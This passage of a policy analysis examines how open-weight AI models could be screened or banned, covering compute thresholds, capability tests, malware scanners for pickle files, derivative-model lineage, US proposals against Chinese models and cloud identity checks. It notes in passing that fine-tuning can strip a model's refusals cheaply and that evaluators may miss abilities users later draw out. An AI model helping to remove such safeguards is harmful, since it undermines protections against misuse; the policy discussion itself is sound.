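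This was already true of some earlier models. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note in Willison (2025).

Lowering the compute threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. In October 2026 a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers and said it was about 100 times lower than the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed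 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, because a Claude model took just under 10²⁶ operations, only about ten times the threshold. Sacks still has a point about startups. If efficient developers can build frontier models with less compute, a threshold low enough to include them will also include companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

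A model's capabilities also depend on how its developer trains it after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 after pretraining, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A rule that counted only pretraining would therefore rank some weaker models above stronger ones.

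One threshold also can't suit every kind of model, because a small specialized model could help someone design a virus more than a large chatbot could. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models and a thousandth of that, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Fixed compute thresholds work especially badly for open models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. A developer that reaches a given capability later can use algorithms discovered in the meantime, so it may need less compute.

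Compute works better for deciding which models to test than which to remove, and a separate standard can be used to decide what happens after testing. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes one under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This standard fits the purpose of a release limit more closely than compute does, but applying it requires someone to predict the harm.

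### Testing what a model can do

A quick capability test consists of a few hundred exam questions on a subject such as virology. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because a model that can answer textbook questions can still be little use to someone in a laboratory. A model may also score low only because the tester prompted it badly.

A more serious test measures how much the model helps people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the central steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

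These trials need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), each group needs about 196 people ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1²). With only 20 people per group, the expected result is two successes without the model and four with it, and a gap that small often comes from luck. If each of the 392 novices spends an eight-hour day on the task, testing one model takes more than 3,100 hours, not counting staff time.

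A test that finds no dangerous abilities also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A 2024 forum discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, raised the concern that outside evaluators with limited access might miss abilities that users would later draw out, since users have more time and can apply techniques discovered afterwards. Open weights solve the access problem, because an evaluator can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals before testing it, but users can do the same and have years to do it.

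Dangerous abilities are also hard to rule out in the strongest models. Companies justify releases partly with tests showing that a model's abilities stay below some dangerous level, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that suitable tests are running out. Once a model passes the hardest test available, its score no longer shows where its abilities end. The evaluation group METR likewise describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policymakers expected them to play. This problem matters for the few models that a release limit is most likely to cover, but not for a hub checking a small bird-recognition model.

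### What malware scanners get wrong

Hubs have much more experience with a simpler task, finding models that carry malicious code. The pickle format stores instructions that the programming language Python follows to rebuild a model, and an attacker can add an instruction that steals passwords or gives a stranger control of the machine. This endangers the person who downloads the file, regardless of how capable the model is. But researchers have carefully measured the errors made in this task, and their results give an idea of what to expect from automated screening.

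Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones to test PickleBall, a program that loads a model while allowing only the operations its software library should need. Ali and Case used the same collection for ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Their scanner traces what a file would do without running it, then uses a language model to judge whether the behaviour is harmless.

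| Tool | Study | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | 0% | 44.0% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
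| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |

DITTO's figures are the best overall, but its developers also built the test. ModelScan's second set of figures looks better than it should because it leaves out the fifth of the collection that the tool failed to scan. Error rates also depend heavily on the test used. Ali and Case found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 6.3% of harmless models in the smaller collection, compared with 28.7% in the larger one.

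False positives also affect some kinds of models more than others. Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 36 belonged to one popular family of image-recognition models, Ultralytics' YOLO. These models use Python's ordinary getattr function when they load. Attackers can use getattr too, so scanners that look for suspicious function names flag these models regardless of how they use it. A keyword search of model cards would make the same kind of mistake, most often flagging harmless models in fields whose normal vocabulary sounds dangerous.

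Of the 37 supposedly malicious files that ModelShield missed, 24 were harmless. In 23 of them, the code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. The other contained no malicious code, as Qin and colleagues also concluded independently. Excluding those 24, ModelShield missed 13 of 60. Even for malware, experts can disagree about which files should be listed as malicious.

DITTO's results depended on which language model did the judging. The default model produced about seven false positives per run and no misses. GPT-4.1-nano produced three false positives and 24 misses, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no errors. The researchers reviewed the default model's 20 false positives from three runs and found that in seven, it had reasoned that the file was harmless but still labelled it likely malicious.

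Scanners do worse on a real hub, where malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on 10,000 uploaded models and checked every file that at least one scanner flagged. Only eight of the 565 flagged files were malicious. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories and found them all harmless.

JFrog (2025), which sells a scanner, complained that existing scanners had "a staggering rate of false positives". It said its own method removed more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produced on Hugging Face, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. If that figure held for Ali and Case's sample and the method still flagged all eight malicious files, about 22 false positives would remain and roughly a quarter of the flags would be right. JFrog's documentation, *Detecting Malicious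 AI Models*, says that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label covers some harmless models and misses some malicious ones.

So far these errors have done little harm to openness, because a warning usually leaves the model available. One of the 21 files wrongly marked "unsafe" came from BoltzGen, a protein-design project whose model had about 600,000 downloads a month. If the label had triggered automatic removal, its users would have lost access to the model on the hub because of a mistake about one function name.

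Dangerous capability is harder to detect than malicious code. Malicious code sits in a particular part of the file and does something observable when it runs, so ModelShield can check a typical model for it in about 12 seconds. But an ability to help with bioweapons is spread across billions of weights. A SafeTensors file has no code to run, so a model stored in that format could pass every malware scan and still be excellent at planning an attack.

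It is also harder to establish whether a model is dangerous than whether a file is malware. Researchers can usually tell by inspecting a file whether it steals passwords. To label a model dangerous, they would have to agree on how much help is too much, for what sort of user, and compared with what other tools. Unlike password-stealing software, a model that understands biological viruses also has many legitimate uses.

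### Why most flagged models would be harmless

When dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub hosts 2 million models, slightly more than the 1.8 million that Kellas and colleagues reported for Hugging Face in July 2025, and 1,000 of the hub's models are dangerous. A test that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 950 dangerous models and 19,990 harmless ones.

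The test flags 950 of the 1,000 dangerous models. It also flags 1% of the 1,999,000 harmless models, which is 19,990. Fewer than 5% of the 20,940 flagged models are dangerous.

If r is the share of models that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)).

For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one wrong flag per 2,100 harmless models. DITTO's rates on malware, 0.7% false positives and no misses, would still produce 13,993 wrong flags and 1,000 right ones.

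The figure of one dangerous model in 2,000 is invented, but it is close to the rate Ali and Case found for malware. ModelShield detected 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in 2026, or about one in 2,600. Models that a release limit should cover may well be much rarer, which would make an even larger share of flags wrong.

Human reviewers could clear the harmless models, but at two hours per model, 20,940 flags would take 41,880 hours, or about 21 people working full time for a year. At 15 minutes each, which might be enough for a copyright complaint, the reviews would take 5,235 hours. At a week each, still far less than a trial with novices would take, they would occupy more than 400 people for a year. New models would add to the work. At 2,500 a day, the rate in Ali and Case's sample, the test would produce about 25 false positives daily, enough to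 occupy six reviewers at two hours per model.

A large company could afford the two-hour version. But the hub in the earlier liability example gains $50 from each model, so deleting all 20,940 would be cheaper.

A second test makes the flags much more accurate, as it does in medical screening. If the hub runs a different test with the same error rates on only the flagged models, about 903 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones fail both. Then 82% of the remaining flags are right, and the review takes about 2,200 hours, but the number of missed models rises from 50 to about 98. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A vaccine model that fails a keyword search because its card mentions pathogens will probably fail a virology quiz too, for much the same reason.

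### Screening only the largest or most popular models

A hub could also avoid most of the work by testing fewer models. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, roughly 1% of the hub. The hub in the example could test only its 20,000 most downloaded models. If dangerous models are no more common in that group than elsewhere, it contains ten of them, and fewer than 5% of the hub's flags would still be correct.

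The results improve only if dangerous models are concentrated among those the hub tests. The table assumes that 100 of the 1,000 dangerous models are among the 20,000 most downloaded, and that 600 are among the 2,000 largest, because larger models tend to be more capable. The error rates and the two hours of review are unchanged.

| Models tested | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous models missed | Review hours |
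|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 million | 950 | 19,990 | 4.5% | 50 | 41,880 |
| 20,000 most downloaded | 95 | 199 | 32% | 905 | 588 |
| 2,000 largest | 570 | 14 | 98% | 430 | 1,168 |

Testing the largest models would catch more than half of the dangerous ones, but it would probably flag more than the estimated 14 harmless ones. That estimate assumes a 1% error rate, which is plausible across a whole hub because it is full of translation tools and image classifiers that are easy to clear. Large harmless models have much more in common with large dangerous ones. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of the 1,400 harmless models in this group, there would be 280 wrong flags, and the share of flags that were correct would fall to 67%.

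The 430 missed models would include small specialized ones, such as biological design tools. A government worried mainly about general models that can run cyberattacks could accept missing these more easily than one worried about engineered viruses.

Popularity is a worse criterion for a release limit than size, because a hub knows a model's size when it is uploaded but learns how popular it is only after people have copied it. The false Qwen2 upload had 108 downloads in its first three days, and another malicious file that Ali and Case found had 126 when they detected it, within an hour of upload. Both counts were well below 1,000. If a hub waited for 1,000 downloads before testing a model that dangerous people want, they could already have copies by the time it was tested.

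## What a ban on one model does to the models built on it

People build open models from other open models. A popular base model, one trained from scratch, can have thousands of descendants on a hub, and whoever bans it has to decide what happens to them.

### How one model becomes thousands

A derivative model starts from the weights of an existing model, its parent. Fine-tuning adapts a single parent to material such as legal contracts or medical notes. Many developers now do this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load on top of the parent's unchanged weights. Merging combines two or more parents, most simply by averaging their weights position by position, so that a 0.2 in one parent and a 0.6 in the other become 0.4 in the merged model. Compression shrinks a model to fit on a smaller machine, usually through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely.

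Developers often apply these steps to models that are already derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, shows five generations in the family of IBM's Granite 3.1. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models in the family of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model, including some that had gone through several merges. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) drew on 3.02 million links between parent and child models, recorded across Hugging Face as of July 2025.

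### Why a rule has to follow the descendants

If a government's ban covers only the base model itself, anyone with a copy can compress the model, rename it and upload it again. The new file keeps nearly all of the original's abilities, but the ban does not apply to it.

If the rule also covers derivatives, it has to define which models count as derivatives, and merging makes that hard. Suppose someone averages the weights of a banned model and a permitted one equally. If people then merge the result equally with four more permitted models, one after another, the banned model's share of the weights falls to about 3% (one half to the fifth power). A lawmaker could set a cut-off at 10% or 50%, but that share doesn't measure how much of the banned model's abilities the merged model has.

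Enforcers would also have to find the models built on the banned one. *modelDNA* (2026) describes Hugging Face's record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Some companies have commercial reasons not to publicize the model they built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

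Comparing weights can help show whether one model was built on another. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers showing that traces of a parent survive fine-tuning, merging and compression, and *Spanner* (2026) proposes a way to measure kinship from the weights alone, even between models with different designs. But these comparisons can start disputes that nobody can settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of a Qwen model, while unrelated pairs typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

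*modelDNA* treats a false match as the worst mistake that a tool for tracing a model's origins can make. Hugging Face had 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, according to *Spanner*, so a tool that wrongly matched 0.1% of them to a banned model would flag about 3,300 unrelated models.

### What Washington considered for Chinese models

The closest the United States has come to such a rule was a series of proposals against Chinese open models. They were much broader than a release limit because they would have judged a model by where its developer was based, whether or not it was dangerous. But several would have worked through hosts and clouds, and they concerned some of the world's most widely copied base models.

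Four of the proposals date from 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The White House considered the executive order mentioned earlier, which would have required hosts of Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. That summer it also circulated draft rules within the administration to use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a nonbinding advisory to discourage American companies from using the models.

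The executive order would have been close to a ban for a hub. Nobody can guarantee the security of a model with billions of weights. The hub in the earlier example earns $50 from a model, so it would keep the model only if it expected to pay less than $50 in claims. A cloud company that charges by the hour might have accepted the risk for a few popular models and raised its prices. The effect on derivatives would have depended on whether a Qwen model that somebody in Ohio fine-tuned still counted as Chinese.

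The Entity List would probably have removed much less. Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, is already on it, and its models remain available. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that the weights of Zhipu's newest model are public and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released.

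None of the 2025 proposals took effect. Axios reported that officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of them, and named Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as a key voice on that side. Reuters' sources gave a different reason for the delay over the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that account is right, concern for open models was only part of what protected DeepSeek, and a change in relations with China could revive the listing.

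The idea of a ban returned in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Krishnan had left the White House by then. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot had denied such accusations the day before, according to ComplexDiscovery.

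Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating what to do, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Five people told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models.

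The effect of the cloud option would have depended heavily on its wording. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and IANS reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a commercial agreement with a Chinese model developer or has paid one. A rule against dealing with Alibaba would therefore not have affected Airbnb's use of Qwen, unless the rule also counted running Alibaba's published weights as dealing with the company. In that case, it would have covered every derivative of those weights on every American cloud.

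Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. A White House official denied that the administration had ever seriously discussed a blanket ban and called the reports "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The denial doesn't contradict the Times report, because the measures in that report all stop short of a blanket ban.

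At the start of December 2026, an ordinary American company could still download, host and run a Chinese open model. The government had put its restrictions elsewhere:

- **Government purchasing.** The Pentagon bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, which proposed covering more Chinese models and all federal contractors. In November the chairmen of the two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
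- **Chips.** The Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes as part of a clampdown on Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

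*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

### What a ban on Chinese models would have removed

The broadest version of these proposals would have required American hosts to remove every Chinese model and every model derived from one. Estimates of how much people use those models vary widely.

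Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day. To exclude old models that software fetches automatically, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14%.

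Those shares count each download toward whoever uploaded the file. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them, had over 22% of downloads. If half of their downloads were of Chinese models, the Chinese share would be about 28%. Two other counts are higher still, at 41% in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, and above 45% in Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), which used the public dashboard that accompanies Longpre and colleagues' paper.

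| Source | Period | Downloads counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models, without repeats, credited to the uploader | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face, as reported by daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the hub | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | 2025 | Recent models, up to a year after release | Over 45% |

A rule that reached derivatives would also remove the repackaged copies, so 17.1% is best treated as a minimum.

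Raw download totals look more dramatic but are less informative. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) reported 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. After removing repeats, Longpre and colleagues found only 2.2 billion downloads of all models in more than five years. Use has grown since, but machines that repeatedly fetch the same file probably account for much of Qwen's total.

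Derivatives are easier to count. A dataset on Hugging Face, from no later than early June 2026, sorts them by type:

| Base models from | Adapters | Other fine-tunes | Compressed copies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| DeepSeek | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 460 | 7,439 |

By August, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, and the number was growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to its report as quoted by Constellation Research. At that pace it would reach about 175,000 in early December, or roughly 5% of all the models on Hugging Face. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, which may include models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope. Hugging Face counts only derivatives whose uploaders disclose the parent model.

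Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives. An adapter does not work without its parent model, so a hub that deleted only the Qwen base models would make 94,320 other uploads useless to anyone who had not already downloaded the right parent. A ban on base models alone would therefore do much of the damage of a ban that also covered derivatives, but would leave renamed and compressed copies online.

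Most of these derivatives have few users. Across Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If Qwen's descendants follow the same pattern, about 2,300 of the 151,448 receive nearly all the downloads. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of how many people would notice a ban, though a little-used model may matter a great deal to the laboratory or small business that made it.

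Banning a widely used model would affect researchers, who need the same weights to repeat an experiment exactly. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of 2026 academic papers relying on a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that use, which works out to about 27% of these single-family papers, and Qwen alone appeared in 22.0%. Among papers that used several families, 62.1% included Qwen, but many of those were comparing a long list of models.

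The most quoted figure for startups' use of Chinese models is also the weakest. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that as many as 80% of American AI startups rely on Chinese open models, citing venture capitalists' estimates. Senator Cotton's office said in a press release that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models, without limiting the claim to AI companies. Neither source gives the number of startups on which the figure is based.

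The House committees' investigation provides better evidence, but only about three companies. A customized Qwen model helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Doshi, a startup founder who opposed a ban, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". DoorDash's answer suggests that for many uses a ban would mean higher bills and some weeks of work, with a few painful exceptions. One would be a startup whose whole product is a fine-tuned Qwen model.

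How long the disruption lasted would also depend on the available alternatives. The House chairmen, who want less use of Chinese models, concede that American developers do not yet offer an open model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

### The letters of July 2026

Two groups wrote to Washington in July 2026 to oppose restrictions. One was the Little Tech Association, made up of nearly 200 startups, which sent a letter to President Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on July 22. It argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading and would leave American startups dependent on a few large suppliers. Its director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". The association's members have a financial interest, since cheap Chinese models save them from paying Anthropic or OpenAI.

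Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, followed two days later. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and protect customers from being locked into one supplier. On safety, they said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to pay for computing and shared datasets, avoid "premature restrictions" and address unlawful distillation with targeted rules. By August 3 the copy on Microsoft's site had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

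Many of the signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them; Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the machines; Hugging Face hosts the files; and Meta and Mistral publish their own weights. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund startups that need cheap models. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because it mainly sells access to closed models. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. On July 23, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not oppose a ban outright, according to Fortune (2026).

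Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, and he considers openness irrelevant to that danger. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may well increase this second danger, he wrote, but forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

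That objection is strong against a ban on business use but weaker against a rule that makes Hugging Face delete a file, because criminals can download from Hugging Face as easily as Airbnb can. Such a rule would still leave existing copies in circulation, as MacCarthy's would.

Amodei also rejected the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial stake, because it sells closed models and the first two measures would slow its cheapest competitors. Critics accuse it of pursuing that interest in the name of security. The testing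 requirement would cover Anthropic too.

### A ban only on models that fail a safety test

Amodei and MacCarthy would judge a model by its test results, wherever it came from. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. Supporters of enforcement can therefore reply that the large numbers above apply to a ban they do not want.

The derivative counts support this reply. Qwen's 134,553 derivatives came from 271 base models, about 500 each, and DeepSeek's 7,439 came from 68, about 110 each. Neither Moonshot nor Zhipu was among the 20 developers with the most derivatives, so each had at most the 3,010 of the developer in 20th place, about 2% of Qwen's total. That count predates K3, but K3 is unlikely to gain many derivatives quickly, because few people have the hardware to fine-tune a 1.56-terabyte model. The models with the most derivatives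 tend to be small and cheap to modify, and most of those would pass.

Some models have far more derivatives than average. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs had 38,823 derivatives from only 17 base models, so at least one of its models must have had more than 2,000. If a model that popular failed a test, banning that one model would disrupt thousands of projects.

A regulator that banned a failed model would also have to decide what to do about the models built on it. Banning all of them would remove harmless derivatives, such as the customer-email sorter, along with those that can still help an attacker. Testing each derivative separately would be fairest, but a trial with novices like the one described earlier takes more than 3,100 hours, so testing 500 derivatives would take about 1.5 million hours. A two-hour review of each would take only 1,000 hours in total, which a regulator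 could manage, but it would settle only the easy cases.

Sorting derivatives by type can reduce the number that need testing. A compressed copy has nearly the same abilities as its parent, so the parent's test result could apply to it too. The same is true of a light fine-tune, which is also among the easiest derivatives to trace. Adapters contain too little to be dangerous on their own. Merges, heavily retrained models and versions cut down to a single task would still need their own tests, because it is hard to predict what they can do from their ancestry.

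A base model can also pass testing and then gain a dangerous ability when somebody fine-tunes it on specialist data. Models built on an approved one would therefore need some scrutiny too, and there are far more of them. Alternatively, testers could try the likely modifications themselves before approving the base model. They could at least afford to remove its refusals, which the House Homeland Security Committee says costs a few thousand dollars in computing for Zhipu's model.

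The size of the problem depends most on when the model is tested. If it fails before its developer publishes the weights, nobody has built other models or a business on it. Moonshot made K3 available on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, so an evaluator could have tested it as an ordinary customer during the 11 days between. But no American rule required Moonshot to wait for the result, and Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and involve the Chinese government.

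## What identity checks at clouds and controls on chips cost academic researchers

To stop people from running banned models they have already downloaded, a government has to act through the hardware. Cloud companies ordinarily can't see what runs on the machines they rent out, so most proposals would have them check customers' identities instead. The proposals' drafters were mainly thinking of large AI companies and foreign hackers. The burden on a university depends mostly on how much computing triggers a check.

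### What a customer would have to hand over

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' know-your-customer checks. The scheme would cover only customers who buy about as much computing as it took to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4.

Such a customer would submit its name, proof of incorporation, tax number and registered address, along with lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. The cloud company would also collect the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key personnel and of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the organization or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing.

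The cloud company would check these details against government registries and track how much computing the customer used. It already bills by the chip-hour, so it could track use without looking at anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

Customers who passed the identity check could still be reported to the government if they matched a "high-risk" profile. The suggested triggers include being on the Entity List, but also things common in academic life, such as having a senior manager affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, or transferring large amounts of data to or from that country. A joint climate project between an American university and one in Beijing could easily match, if it ever used enough computing to be checked. The government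 could also order the cloud company to stop serving a customer who violated the scheme. The company would keep records of whom it served and refused.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies, including checking what customers use the computing for. It suggests that a company could report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and that customers should be able to appeal.

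A cloud company can measure a customer's total computing accurately, and can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model. Programs that sort computing jobs by type have reached 95% accuracy in research, though mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A cloud company can close an account at any time, but it can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

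### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The US government proposed a less intrusive scheme that would have covered far more people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to any American company that rents out computing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The company would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the identity of every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. The Commerce Department left out national ID numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

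The proposed identity check applied to any amount of computing, even free trials. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal also covered services such as content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI.

A company that could not verify a customer could refuse to open the account, or monitor the account while it kept trying. It would need a procedure for legitimate customers who failed the check, and would have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict the accounts of a particular foreigner, or of everyone in a foreign jurisdiction, after finding that the person or jurisdiction was a source of cyberattacks. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help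 with such attacks.

The Commerce Department put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many firms the rule would cover (25 to 1,837) or how many new accounts each would have to check (100 to 1,000 a year). It estimated that one check would take 20 minutes and cost the company $39.

Even the upper figure may be too low, since a large cloud company could open far more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. The estimate also covers only American companies' costs, so it leaves out the time customers spend on the check and the work they lose if they fail it.

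For academics, the $39 cost of an identity check could matter most where the account is free. Suppose a cloud company gives $25 of free computing to each of 200 foreign students in an online course. The credits cost it at most $5,000, but the checks cost $7,800. The company might keep the programme to attract future customers, or offer it only to Americans.

Small organizations would also face fixed costs. Commerce estimates that a firm would spend about $11,200 to study the rule and set up a programme, then at least $6,600 a year to update and certify it. An academic consortium that buys cloud time in bulk and passes it on to member colleges might count as a reseller and have to pay these costs. If it had 100 accounts, it would pay at least $66 per account each year, not including the cost of the identity checks themselves.

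When the Commerce Department asked for comments on the idea in 2021, many of the 21 commenters supported keeping records on customers. But some argued that skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others said foreign customers would move to companies outside the United States. Heim and colleagues report similar criticism of the 2024 version, and distinguish that version from their own proposal, which exempts ordinary customers.

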